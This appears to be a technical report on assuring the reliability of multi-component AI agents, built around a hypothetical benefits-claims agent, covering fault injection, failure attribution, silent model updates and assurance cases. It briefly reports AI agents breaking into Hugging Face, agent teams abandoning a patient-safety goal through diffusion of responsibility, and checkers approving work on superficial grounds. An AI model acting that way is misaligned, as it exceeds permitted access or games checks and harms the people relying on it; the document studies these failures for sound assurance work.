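Nolte and colleagues propose a reading of Article 15 in which a provider combines assessments of the components into one for the system. This can work for a short chain. If the claims agent only had to complete three steps, each with a known reliability of 95%, the provider could claim a reliability of at least 85% for the whole task without knowing how failures at different steps are related.

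It works much less well for the checker. We cannot tell from component assessments alone whether the agent sends out wrong decisions on about 0.5% of claims, as we would expect if errors were independent, or on as many as 5%. This is a serious weakness in the legal reading, because Article 15 suggests redundancy as a way to make systems robust, and separate assessments are least informative about redundant components.

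The reading is much more defensible if aggregation includes measuring how the components' failures depend on one another. For the claims agent, the provider would need to:

- test the deciding model on documents that the retriever actually found, because its success rate on perfect documents says little about its work in the agent;
- run all the components on the same claims and record which ones fail together;
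- check any constraints that link the components' answers;
- measure how errors persist over time if the agent stores its decisions.

Separate assessments would still help the provider to find faults and decide which component to improve.

### Why the guarantee lapses when components adapt

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of components that they tested. Replacing a model invalidates the certificate, even if the new model is better.

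Suppose the retriever is perfect, the deciding model is wrong on 5% of claims, and the checker misses 5% of those errors. The agent sends out wrong decisions on 0.25% of claims. Now suppose we replace the deciding model with one that is wrong on only 4% of claims, but the checker misses all of its errors. The checker could still be right on 95% of claims overall, so neither component would look worse when tested separately. Yet the agent would send out wrong decisions on 4% of claims, sixteen times as many.

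Memory can cause the same kind of change without a new model. If the agency measured joint success rates on 717 claims at 100 a day, the test would take more than a week, and the agent would be different by the last claims because its memory would have changed. The agency could prevent this by freezing the memory, but the certificate would then apply only to the frozen copy.

The anytime-valid certificate does not solve this problem, because it stays in force once the evidence reaches the required level, whatever happens next. Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed that their software kept a certificate through 340 consecutive failures. This is statistically correct, since later failures do not change the probability that the test would issue a false certificate. For an adaptive agent, however, such a certificate describes past performance, and nobody has yet measured how quickly it becomes a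 poor guide to current performance.

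## Testing the assembled system

Measuring how often components fail together misses some failures caused by what they pass to one another. To find these, a developer has to run the assembled system and, for the rarer ones, break it on purpose.

### Failures that component tests miss

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a question-answering system whose quality score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.82 to 0.59 while every component kept passing its health checks. Rebuilding the search index had changed how the retriever scored documents, and 40% of the documents it returned were irrelevant. The language model still wrote fluent answers from them, and nobody noticed the problem for eleven days.

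The claims agent could fail in similar ways:

- The retriever returns last year's rule in the correct format, and the deciding model applies it faithfully.
- A caseworker's note to disregard a withdrawn medical report disappears when the retriever shortens the file.
- The deciding model leaves the dates for the checker to verify, while the checker assumes that the deciding model has already done so.
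- The agent stores a wrong refusal and later follows it as a precedent.

Component tests would probably miss all of these failures because they usually supply correct documents and complete instructions, give the tested component sole responsibility, and start with an empty memory.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) reports a search system that did worse with stronger components, just as the claims agent could do worse with a better deciding model. Accuracy was 55% with larger search models and 59% with smaller ones, although an expert using the paper's analysis tool had expected the larger models to do better. The larger retrieval model returned more passages that resembled the right one but weren't useful, and these led the larger ranking model to make mistakes.

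Improvements can also overlap. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that four changes to a search system, tested separately, raised a quality score by a total of 0.194. The combined system gained only 28% of that, partly because several components did the same job. The comparison is rough because the combined system did not contain exactly the same components.

### Failures recorded in practice

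Paul and Nandy classified 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They identified 23 kinds of failure and grouped them by where each began: retrieval (38 incidents), generation (31), tools (29), the code that coordinates components (28) and the conversion of data between them (24).

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong results. These failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true share of silent failures may be higher, because the sample includes only incidents that had a documented cause and that either affected users or alerted an engineer. The sample also contains no successes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such systems fail.

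Paul and Nandy attribute the loss of 23% of one system's results to the number 0.85 becoming 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between Python and TypeScript. The real cause was probably something else, because both languages normally store those two numbers identically.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied traces, records of what agents wrote and did during a task. Six experts identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 traces, and an LLM then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems.

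| Class | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished, ignoring its requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

A single agent can also repeat steps or ignore requirements, so these shares do not measure how many failures a component test would miss. The LLM labeller missed 23% of the failures that human experts marked in a comparison set. The traces come from older models, mostly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models probably fail in different proportions.

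The findings on verification are likely to hold for longer because they concern what a checker tests for. Many of the systems had checkers that examined only superficial features. One approved a chess program because it compiled, although it did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check that the output met the task's overall goal raised that system's success rate by 15.6% with the same model.

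### How errors spread in different arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. It tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the paper's average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | "Error amplification" | Failure rate relative to one agent |
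|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Agents work alone and a program joins their outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| A coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the length of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of extra wrong answers. Agents working independently of one another failed on only about 18% more tasks than a single agent. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other factors, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

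The study also reports only one error amplification figure per arrangement, covering all six benchmarks, so it cannot show whether an arrangement amplifies errors more on some tasks than on others. Its most robust finding is that adding agents helps less when the single agent is already better. When a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, teams tended to do worse than that agent alone.

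### Planting faults at each interface

Testing starts with end-to-end runs on claims drawn from the operational profile, with the real memory, tools and time limits. These runs measure the agent's reliability directly, but they provide little evidence about the causes of failure because they produce few failures to examine. If the agent sends out wrong decisions on 0.5% of claims, a test of 1,000 claims will produce only about five.

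Fault injection produces failures faster. A tester alters what one component passes to another and compares the result with an unaltered run. The agency could test the claims agent this way.

| Interface | Planted fault | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever to deciding model | No documents, unrelated documents, or last year's rule | Does the decision change, and does the checker stop it? |
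| Deciding model to checker | The page of evidence is missing | Does the checker hold the claim or guess? |
| Checker to payment code | The checker's answer never arrives | Does the claim wait for a caseworker? |
| Memory to retriever | One wrong refusal among the stored cases | How many later refusals follow it? |

*When Failures Propagate* (2026) separates faults that replace whole documents, which can be visible in a trace, from faults that change a single fact and leave the document on topic. Last year's rule is also hard to spot because it is still on topic.

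In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults such as lost, incomplete and corrupted messages between agents. They ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in failure. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning, but the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. An agent can easily notice when a message doesn't arrive, but an incomplete one may look normal.

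The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the model. A flat arrangement succeeded on 53.0% of faulted runs, while a chain and a hierarchy each succeeded on about 3%. Nearly all of this advantage came from runs with faults in the evidence sent to the final verifier or decision-maker, which could get the same information by another route in the flat arrangement. For faults in earlier messages, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. The claims agent's checker has a similar second route because it can access the rules itself, but this doesn't help if both routes lead to the same outdated copy.

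Fault injection can also test safeguards. Paul and Nandy injected 23 kinds of fault into a six-component system and ran 100 trials of each. Quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures. One check measured how closely the retrieved documents matched the query. It would probably miss last year's rule retrieved in place of this year's, because both match the query equally well.

Testers can learn from a planted fault only if it had a chance to do harm. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) corrupted the arguments in agents' tool calls, but Gemini 2.0 Flash made no call in 165 of 175 such runs. Counting those 165 runs would make the agent look more resistant to faults than it is. Similarly, *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a tester can say an agent ignored contrary evidence only if the evidence was visible before the agent first used a false fact.

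### How many retrieval errors reach the decision

Suppose the agency selects 400 claims for which the retriever found the right documents. It runs each claim four times, starting from the same copy of the memory each time, once with retrieval unchanged and once with each of three retrieval faults. Caseworkers then judge the results.

| Documents supplied | Deciding model wrong | Wrong decisions sent out | Share of faults that reach the claimant |
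|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 1 | |
| None | 80 | 5 | 1% |
| Unrelated | 120 | 9 | 2% |
| Last year's rule | 260 | 65 | 16% |

The last column is

(W₁ − W₀) / n,

where W₁ is the number of wrong decisions sent out with the fault, W₀ the number without it, and n the number of claims. For last year's rule this is (65 − 1)/400, or 16%. With 400 claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 20%.

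Subtracting W₀ removes errors that the agent would have made anyway. In the tool-call experiment, only the run with the planted fault was wrong in 286 pairs of runs, and only the run without it was wrong in another 47, so counting just the 286 would have overstated the harm.

The agency then weights each fault by how often it occurs in real use. Suppose the retriever fails on 5% of claims, and 60% of these failures involve an outdated rule, 20% no documents and 20% unrelated ones. The average share of these failures that reaches the claimant is 0.6 × 16% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 10.2%. Retrieval errors therefore add wrong decisions on about 0.5% of all claims (5% × 10.2%).

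That rate is twice the 0.25% predicted by assuming that every retrieval error produces a wrong decision and that the checker catches 95% of wrong decisions. The first assumption is too pessimistic, because the deciding model still got 140 of the 400 claims right when it was given last year's rule. But the checker missed 65 of the 260 wrong decisions, which is 25% rather than the assumed 5%.

Measurements on a real system also differ greatly by type of fault. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory system of a model that works with text and images. The model's answers were wrong 45% of the time when the fault hid a needed record and 8% of the time when it added a distracting one, the same rate as in the control runs. Wrong values inside a record were hard to diagnose. The model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases when asked to look for its own mistake.

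Tests for memory errors need to run longer because the errors affect later claims. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separately measures whether an error remains in memory, whether ordinary answers rely on it, and whether a direct question brings it out. The agency could plant one wrong refusal and count the new wrong refusals that the agent makes and stores because of it. If each wrong refusal causes 0.6 more on average, the planted one leads to 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + ..., or 1.5 new wrong refusals in total. If each causes more than one, the number keeps growing until the agent runs out of similar claims or somebody intervenes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a similar threshold for errors spreading between agents.

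### Perfect and faulty substitutes

Planted errors may be more or less harmful than real ones. To check, the agency can have caseworkers assemble the right documents for a random sample of claims, then run the agent on those claims twice, once with the retriever's documents and once with the caseworkers'.

In the example above, the agent sends out wrong decisions on 0.25% of claims when it has correct documents. Retrieval errors add about 0.51 points, for a total of 0.76%. On 2,000 claims, the agency should expect about 15 wrong decisions with the real retriever and five with the perfect one. If there are 40 with the real retriever, its natural errors do much more harm than the planted ones, perhaps because they fall on claims that are already difficult.

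Testers can test the components that should catch errors by replacing another component with a deliberately faulty one. For example, the agency could replace the deciding model with a program that sends the checker decisions known to be wrong. Testers should use mistakes that the deciding model has made, because invented ones may be easier to catch.

The agency could also tell the deciding model that no checker will review its work. If the model then verifies more dates and makes fewer errors, it had been relying on the checker for part of its job.

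### Tracing a failure to its origin

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the origin of a failure as the earliest step whose error leads to it. That step may come long before anything looks wrong. *SETA* (2026) notes that even the first component to fail a check may have received a subtle error from an earlier one.

Automated tracing of failures is still unreliable. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method in a 2025 study of 127 multi-agent systems identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer method reached 71.2% for the agent and 55.2% for the step on one part of a benchmark. Some failures may also have no single origin. *Rethinking Failure Attribution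 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several explanations of the same failure can be defensible.

A stronger test is to correct the suspected step and let the agent continue from there. If the agency replaces last year's rule with the current one and the decision becomes right, retrieval is a plausible cause of the error. But a rerun can succeed by luck. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) reran failed tasks with no changes, and 45.5% of those that used Claude Opus 5 succeeded. The agency should therefore rerun each claim several times with the correction and several times without it.

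Tracing many failures can reveal a faulty handoff. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined three systems that write research reports and attributed 53% to 100% of the errors in their final reports to the coordinating agent. In one system, reports sometimes cited another agent's notes instead of the original documents. Readers could not find the source from these citations, even if the notes were accurate and the citations correctly formatted.

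### When every agent leaves the check to others

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent using the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating only 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis in the 100-patient test set brought the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

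In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program, the largest gap among five Claude models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at three points. So a small gap on one task does not show that a team will be safe on another.

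Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice the harm and try to fix it. The single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to four once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The LLM that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

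The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting it, with authority to change any file. Appointing that programmer without the specification helped less consistently. Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat partly helped on the sepsis task with two models.

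For the claims agent, this suggests making one component responsible for the whole decision and letting it reopen any step. The agency would still have to test this, because Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and chose two programming tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap.

### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but agents that interact in practice may work for different people. For instance, claimants might use their own agents to compete for a limited number of medical assessments. Paliskara and colleagues studied such conflicts in 77 scenarios with up to five models. They compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams of separate agents, one for each person.

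Teams did worse overall than the coordinator in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams using Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Each setting had its own problems and remedies.

| Shared resource | What went wrong | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Many agents in large teams never acted, and teams did not put the most valuable jobs first | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
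| Queue for software changes | Agents rarely put the most valuable changes first | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Agents offered urgent patients a later date or other advice | Instructions to book a same-day visit before ending the call |
| Group orders and bookings | Agents placed the order before reading others' messages | Blocking the order until the agent had read them |

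The group orders show that an instruction can get lost even after it is sent. The agent placing the order had been sent the relevant request in 94% to 99% of cases, so a test of message delivery would have found almost nothing wrong. But the agent had the request in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. When the request was in view, the final order met it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not.

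### Do results carry over to another arrangement?

A remedy that works in one arrangement can fail in another. A lead agent helped with the computing budget, but in reruns of failed group orders with Opus 5, allowing only a lead to place the order raised the success rate from 45.5% to just 47.4%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73.1%.

More communication between agents does not always improve results. Direct messages raised Opus 5's result on the computing budget from 7% to 30% of the best possible. But at the clinic, where agents could already share patient notes, direct messages lowered its success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%.

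Kim and colleagues found equally large differences between tasks. A team with a coordinator scored 63.1% on financial analysis, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. On planning tasks in a game, the team scored 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. The financial work divided naturally into parts that agents could do at the same time, whereas each step in the game depended on the one before.

Their statistical model chose the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations from the same benchmarks, but it predicted actual success rates poorly on a new benchmark. Rankings of arrangements may therefore carry over between similar tasks, but a reliability claim requires the success rate.

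In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use measurements on individual agents to try to predict how errors spread through a system. They compare each agent's inputs and outputs in normal and faulted runs, estimate how strongly it passes on different kinds of error, and combine these estimates along the connections between agents. Across six arrangements, the predicted sensitivity to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured sensitivity, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method. The agency could use such predictions to decide where to plant faults first. The predictions cannot replace the end-to-end test, because they estimate how much the output changes, not how often it becomes wrong.

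The kinds of failure that can occur also depend on how the agents are arranged. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of the 14 kinds of failure that Cemri and colleagues identified, including loss of a shared conversation history, do not arise in this setting, but it introduces new ones, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done the job.

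The agency can use published results to choose which faults to plant, but it has to measure their effects in its own system. For example, if it starts giving the checker a summary instead of the full file, the old figure of 16% for outdated rules no longer applies, even though the models haven't changed.

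## Keeping evidence valid when a component is replaced

Suppose the supplier of the deciding model releases a new version, and the agency switches to it without changing anything else. Repeating every test would be safest, but it would take hundreds of hours, and some of the old evidence does not depend on the deciding model. The agency needs a way to tell which results are still valid.

### How much a new version changes

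Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a hosted model's behaviour has changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), hosted models graded essays before and after five version updates. No update passed a test of whether agreement with human graders had stayed about the same, and agreement clearly changed in four of the five. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose by 0.025 to 0.059 between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 between 4.5 and 4.6.

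A behaviour can also disappear in one model version and return in a later one. According to *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests embedded in the documentation of Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) points out that newer models are not always more reliable and recommends retesting agents at regular intervals.

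Behaviour can change without a new version number. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Grok 4's website gave one piece of pseudo-science scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later the scores were between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The average through the API stayed at 24.8, so a developer testing there would have missed the shift. The paper attributes it to a configuration change that xAI did not officially document.

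### An assurance case for the claims agent

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three main parts of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts relevant to the claim, such as test results or proofs. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

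A good assurance case also lists its defeaters, the conditions that would make the argument fail. A small assurance case for the claims agent might look like this.

| Statement | Evidence | Defeaters | After the new model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds the statutory maximum | A proof about the payment code | A payment route that bypasses the code | Stands |
| The retriever finds the right documents on at least 91% of claims | 190 successes on 200 test claims | A change in how the agent searches | Stands, unless the deciding model writes the search terms |
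| The deciding model is right on at least 91% of claims | 190 successes on 200 test claims | A new model or a different mix of claims | Needs a new test |
| The checker stops most wrong decisions | A trial on the deciding model's real errors, and the use of two different models | New kinds of error, or one model in both roles | Needs a new test and perhaps a new argument |
| The agent sends out wrong decisions on fewer than 1% of claims | Two wrong decisions in 628 test claims | Any change in how often components fail together | Needs a new test |

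The last column is the result of a change-impact analysis, which starts from the replaced component and follows every link to a statement that depends on it. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each part of an assurance case for reuse, rechecking or revision. The method finds every affected part but also flags some unaffected ones. Unnecessary testing is a much less serious mistake than relying on a result that no longer holds. However, such an analysis can follow only recorded links. If nobody wrote down that the deciding model chooses the search terms, the retriever's old results will wrongly appear valid.

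A new test is not always enough after a component is replaced. Part of the reason for trusting the checker was that it used a different model from the one it checked. If the supplier withdraws the old deciding model and the agency switches to the model the checker already uses, that reason no longer holds. The agency must then either change the checker's model or base its argument entirely on how many of the new model's errors the checker catches.

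A statement can also remain true after a component is replaced but no longer be enough. Suppose the old model stopped when the payment tool timed out, but the new one tries again. Every payment still stays within the maximum, but a claimant might receive the same payment twice. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which sets conditions for upgrading robot components, requires developers to revalidate every combination that includes a component whose failure or retry behavior has changed. It also requires fresh approval for any new permission.

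Some of the work behind a lapsed test result can be reused. Caseworkers spent about 314 hours, or half an hour per claim, determining the correct decisions for the 628 test claims. Those decisions stay correct as long as the law doesn't change, so the agency can run the new version on the same claims and have a program compare its decisions with the caseworkers'. The agency should add new claims if the mix of claims it receives has changed or if anyone has used the old test claims to improve the agent.

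*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) suggests targeted tests for minor changes and renewed evaluation for changes to core behaviour. Replacing the deciding model clearly belongs in the second group, even if the supplier calls the update minor. (Whether the law also requires a new conformity assessment is a separate question.)

### What the agency has to record

The agency can do an impact analysis only if it knows exactly what it tested. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) proposes storing a "scope fingerprint" with each result, covering the model, its settings, the tools, the data, the test and the resource limits. For the claims agent, the record would need at least the following.

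| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, host, dated version name and settings |
| Prompts | The full standing instructions and templates |
| Tools | The version of each tool and the description that the model reads |
| Memory | A copy of the stored cases at the time of the test |
| Permissions | The files each component can open and the actions it can take |
| Test | The claims, the right decisions, the grading program and the pass mark |

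*Update Opacity* (2026) also says that new staff instructions and override procedures can matter for reassessment under EU law, so the agency should keep versions of those too.

These are the versioned records that Nannini and colleagues consider necessary for detecting drift. They also say the provider's foundational task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The agency should compare each new snapshot with the assessed baseline as well as with last month's version, so that small losses do not build up unnoticed.

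Memory snapshots help explain a decline. Suppose the agent's memory has grown since the original test, and a large test of all four combinations gives these success rates.

| | Memory at the original test | Memory now |
|---|---|---|
| Old deciding model | 95% | 94% |
| New deciding model | 95% | 91% |

Either change alone lowers the score by at most one percentage point, but together they lower it by four. The new model may be following bad precedents more readily. If so, cleaning the memory could help more than returning to the old model. Without the old snapshot, the agency would see only the fall from 94% to 91% and would probably blame the model alone.

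*Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* also keeps separate histories for improvements to the agent, corrections to the checker that grades it, and changes to the acceptance conditions. If the agency discovers that six of the 200 decisions it used as correct answers were wrong, and the deciding model had been right on all six, the model's score rises from 95% to 98% even though the model has not improved.

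### Updates without notice

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users but that the supplier does not disclose. All nine providers they examined offer model names that include a date or other version label, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. The agency should therefore request a specific version by name. This prevents the supplier from switching the agency to the next model unannounced, though filters and other surrounding software may still change.

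Stronger identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the same files are in service. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other provider or host in their sample.

For other hosted models, the agency can send a fixed set of prompts every day and look for changes in the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* used such prompts at temperature zero and detected within hours that the provider had restricted access to an older Claude model. A slightly different model is harder to detect than a loss of access, because answers vary a little even at temperature zero. An unusual result does not by itself show whether the decisions have become worse, so the agency should retest.

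The agency can stay on an old version only while some host still offers it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Moving to a second host could give the agency several more months, but Abraham and Bucknall also found that hosts run nominally identical models differently. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, and most hosts do not say what numerical precision they use. The agency therefore has to treat a change of host as another replacement and trace its effects in the same way.

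Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring suppliers to act after three kinds of change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in outputs would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or standing instruction would require disclosure. The disclosure requirement would help the agency most, because the agency would learn of changes that leave the model's weights untouched. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that suppliers could still tune their systems to the standard prompts used to measure drift.

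### Introducing the new version in stages

A statistical acceptance test can show that the new deciding model is accurate enough, but the rest of the agent may still depend on something the model no longer does. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose four compatibility checks for robots whose skills come in replaceable modules. For the claims agent, the checks would be:

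- **Interface:** does the new model return decisions in the format that the checker expects?
- **Policy:** do the existing rules cover everything the new model can do?
- **Behaviour:** does it make more errors, take longer or retry more often?
- **Recovery:** can the agency stop it safely and restore the old version?

A new version that fails the interface checks is rejected immediately. One that passes moves on to isolated tests and then to shadow deployment, in which it receives live inputs but the old version stays in control. It can take over only after these stages, with monitoring and the option of rollback.

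Qin and colleagues compared this procedure with immediate replacement on a simulated robot arm, over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Immediate replacement had a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged procedure had a success rate of 67.4% with no unsafe activations. Shadow deployment revealed the 40% of regressions that isolated tests missed.

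These results support staging upgrades, but they do not guarantee that a staged upgrade is safe. If each seed counts as one independent trial, 15 clean trials support only an unsafe rate below about 18%. The experiment also tested only faults that the four checks cover, whereas a real update could fail in a way that none of them covers. Rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where the new version drifted after activation, so the agency should rehearse rollback before relying on it.

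Shadow deployment would suit the claims agent because caseworkers can compare the old and new versions by judging only the claims on which the versions disagree. Suppose the agency runs both deciding models on 2,000 claims and they disagree about whether to grant 120 of them. Caseworkers find that the new model is right on 70 of these and the old one on 50. The new model is therefore right on 20 more of the 2,000 claims, an estimated gain of one percentage point in accuracy.

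Mistakes that both models make remain hidden, so the agency also needs a random sample to estimate the error rate. Shadow deployment does not show how the new model's decisions would affect later ones, because those decisions do not enter the live agent's memory.

### Assurance cases that change with the system

Traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that all three assumptions are harder to maintain for AI agents. The agent's tools and prompts may change, an AI may select or summarise the evidence, and updates may arrive faster than people can revise the argument.

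*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with introducing the idea of a dynamic safety case, which engineers update throughout a system's life. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires indicators that show when a statement in the safety case may be false. For the claims agent, one indicator could be the share of refusals that cite a rule no longer in force. If that share rose above a preset limit, the agency would re-examine the statement about the retriever.

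*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes planning for changes at the design stage. Engineers mark the statements that will need fresh evidence and estimate what it would cost to produce. When the system changes, review starts with those statements. Software can help renew the evidence for low-impact statements, while people handle the high-stakes ones.

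A modular assurance case has a separate argument, or module, for each component. Modules rely only on each other's conclusions, so replacing a component may require changing just one module. This saves work, but it can hide the failures that matter most in a composed system. For example, if the new deciding model is more accurate than the old one, its module's conclusion still holds, so nothing prompts a review of how well the checker catches the new model's errors. The assurance case therefore needs a separate module on how the components work together, to be reviewed after every replacement.

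Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for showing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. It combines a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version, continuing measurements and a record of approval. The comparison only has to show "no statistically significant degradation", which is too weak. If the agency tested each version on 200 different claims, an ordinary significance test would miss a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10% about half the time. The agency should instead require evidence that any degradation is smaller than a stated limit.

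The worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the claim in the assurance case is only that the new process is no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% for a human paired with GPT-4o and 3.0% for two humans.

The structure is useful, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The example also compares the 2.8% itself with a 5% limit, although its main argument concerns the difference between the two processes. A five-point limit on that difference would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. With a new version of GPT-4o, the 2.8% would need to be measured again, while the 3.0% for two humans would remain valid.

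### Safety cases at OpenAI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question for research. OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

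OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, the safety argument depends more on its alignment and the controls around it. A change in what a model is allowed to do can therefore invalidate the argument even if the model itself stays the same.

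The agency could not adopt a supplier's safety case as its own. Evidence that a model stays within its permissions may support one module of the agency's assurance case, but it does not show that the model reads medical reports correctly or that the checker catches its mistakes.

### Confirmation bias and confidence

Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, object that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 supports this objection. The plane caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

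Frequent updates strengthen this bias, because marking an old result as still valid takes no work, while replacing it may take weeks. To counter the bias, somebody outside the project can search for defeaters, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make part of their Assurance 2.0 method. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* fixes the acceptance conditions before developers start to optimise, which prevents them from choosing a pass mark that suits the results. The agency could also retest a random selection of the statements marked as standing. None of these measures helps with a danger that nobody has imagined, so caseworkers still need to recheck a random sample of live decisions.

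The other main objection is that nobody knows how to measure confidence in a whole argument. In 2017 Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating it and showed that they could give implausible results. A cautious assessor can avoid these methods by adding up the probabilities that each statement in the argument is false. If the conclusion depends on five statements all being true, and the assessor gives each a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, however the statements are related.

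Even a small doubt can outweigh the failure rate that an assurance case supports. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the agent fails on no more than 1% of claims, and assumes the worst otherwise, namely that it always fails. The probability of failure on the next claim is then at most

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%.

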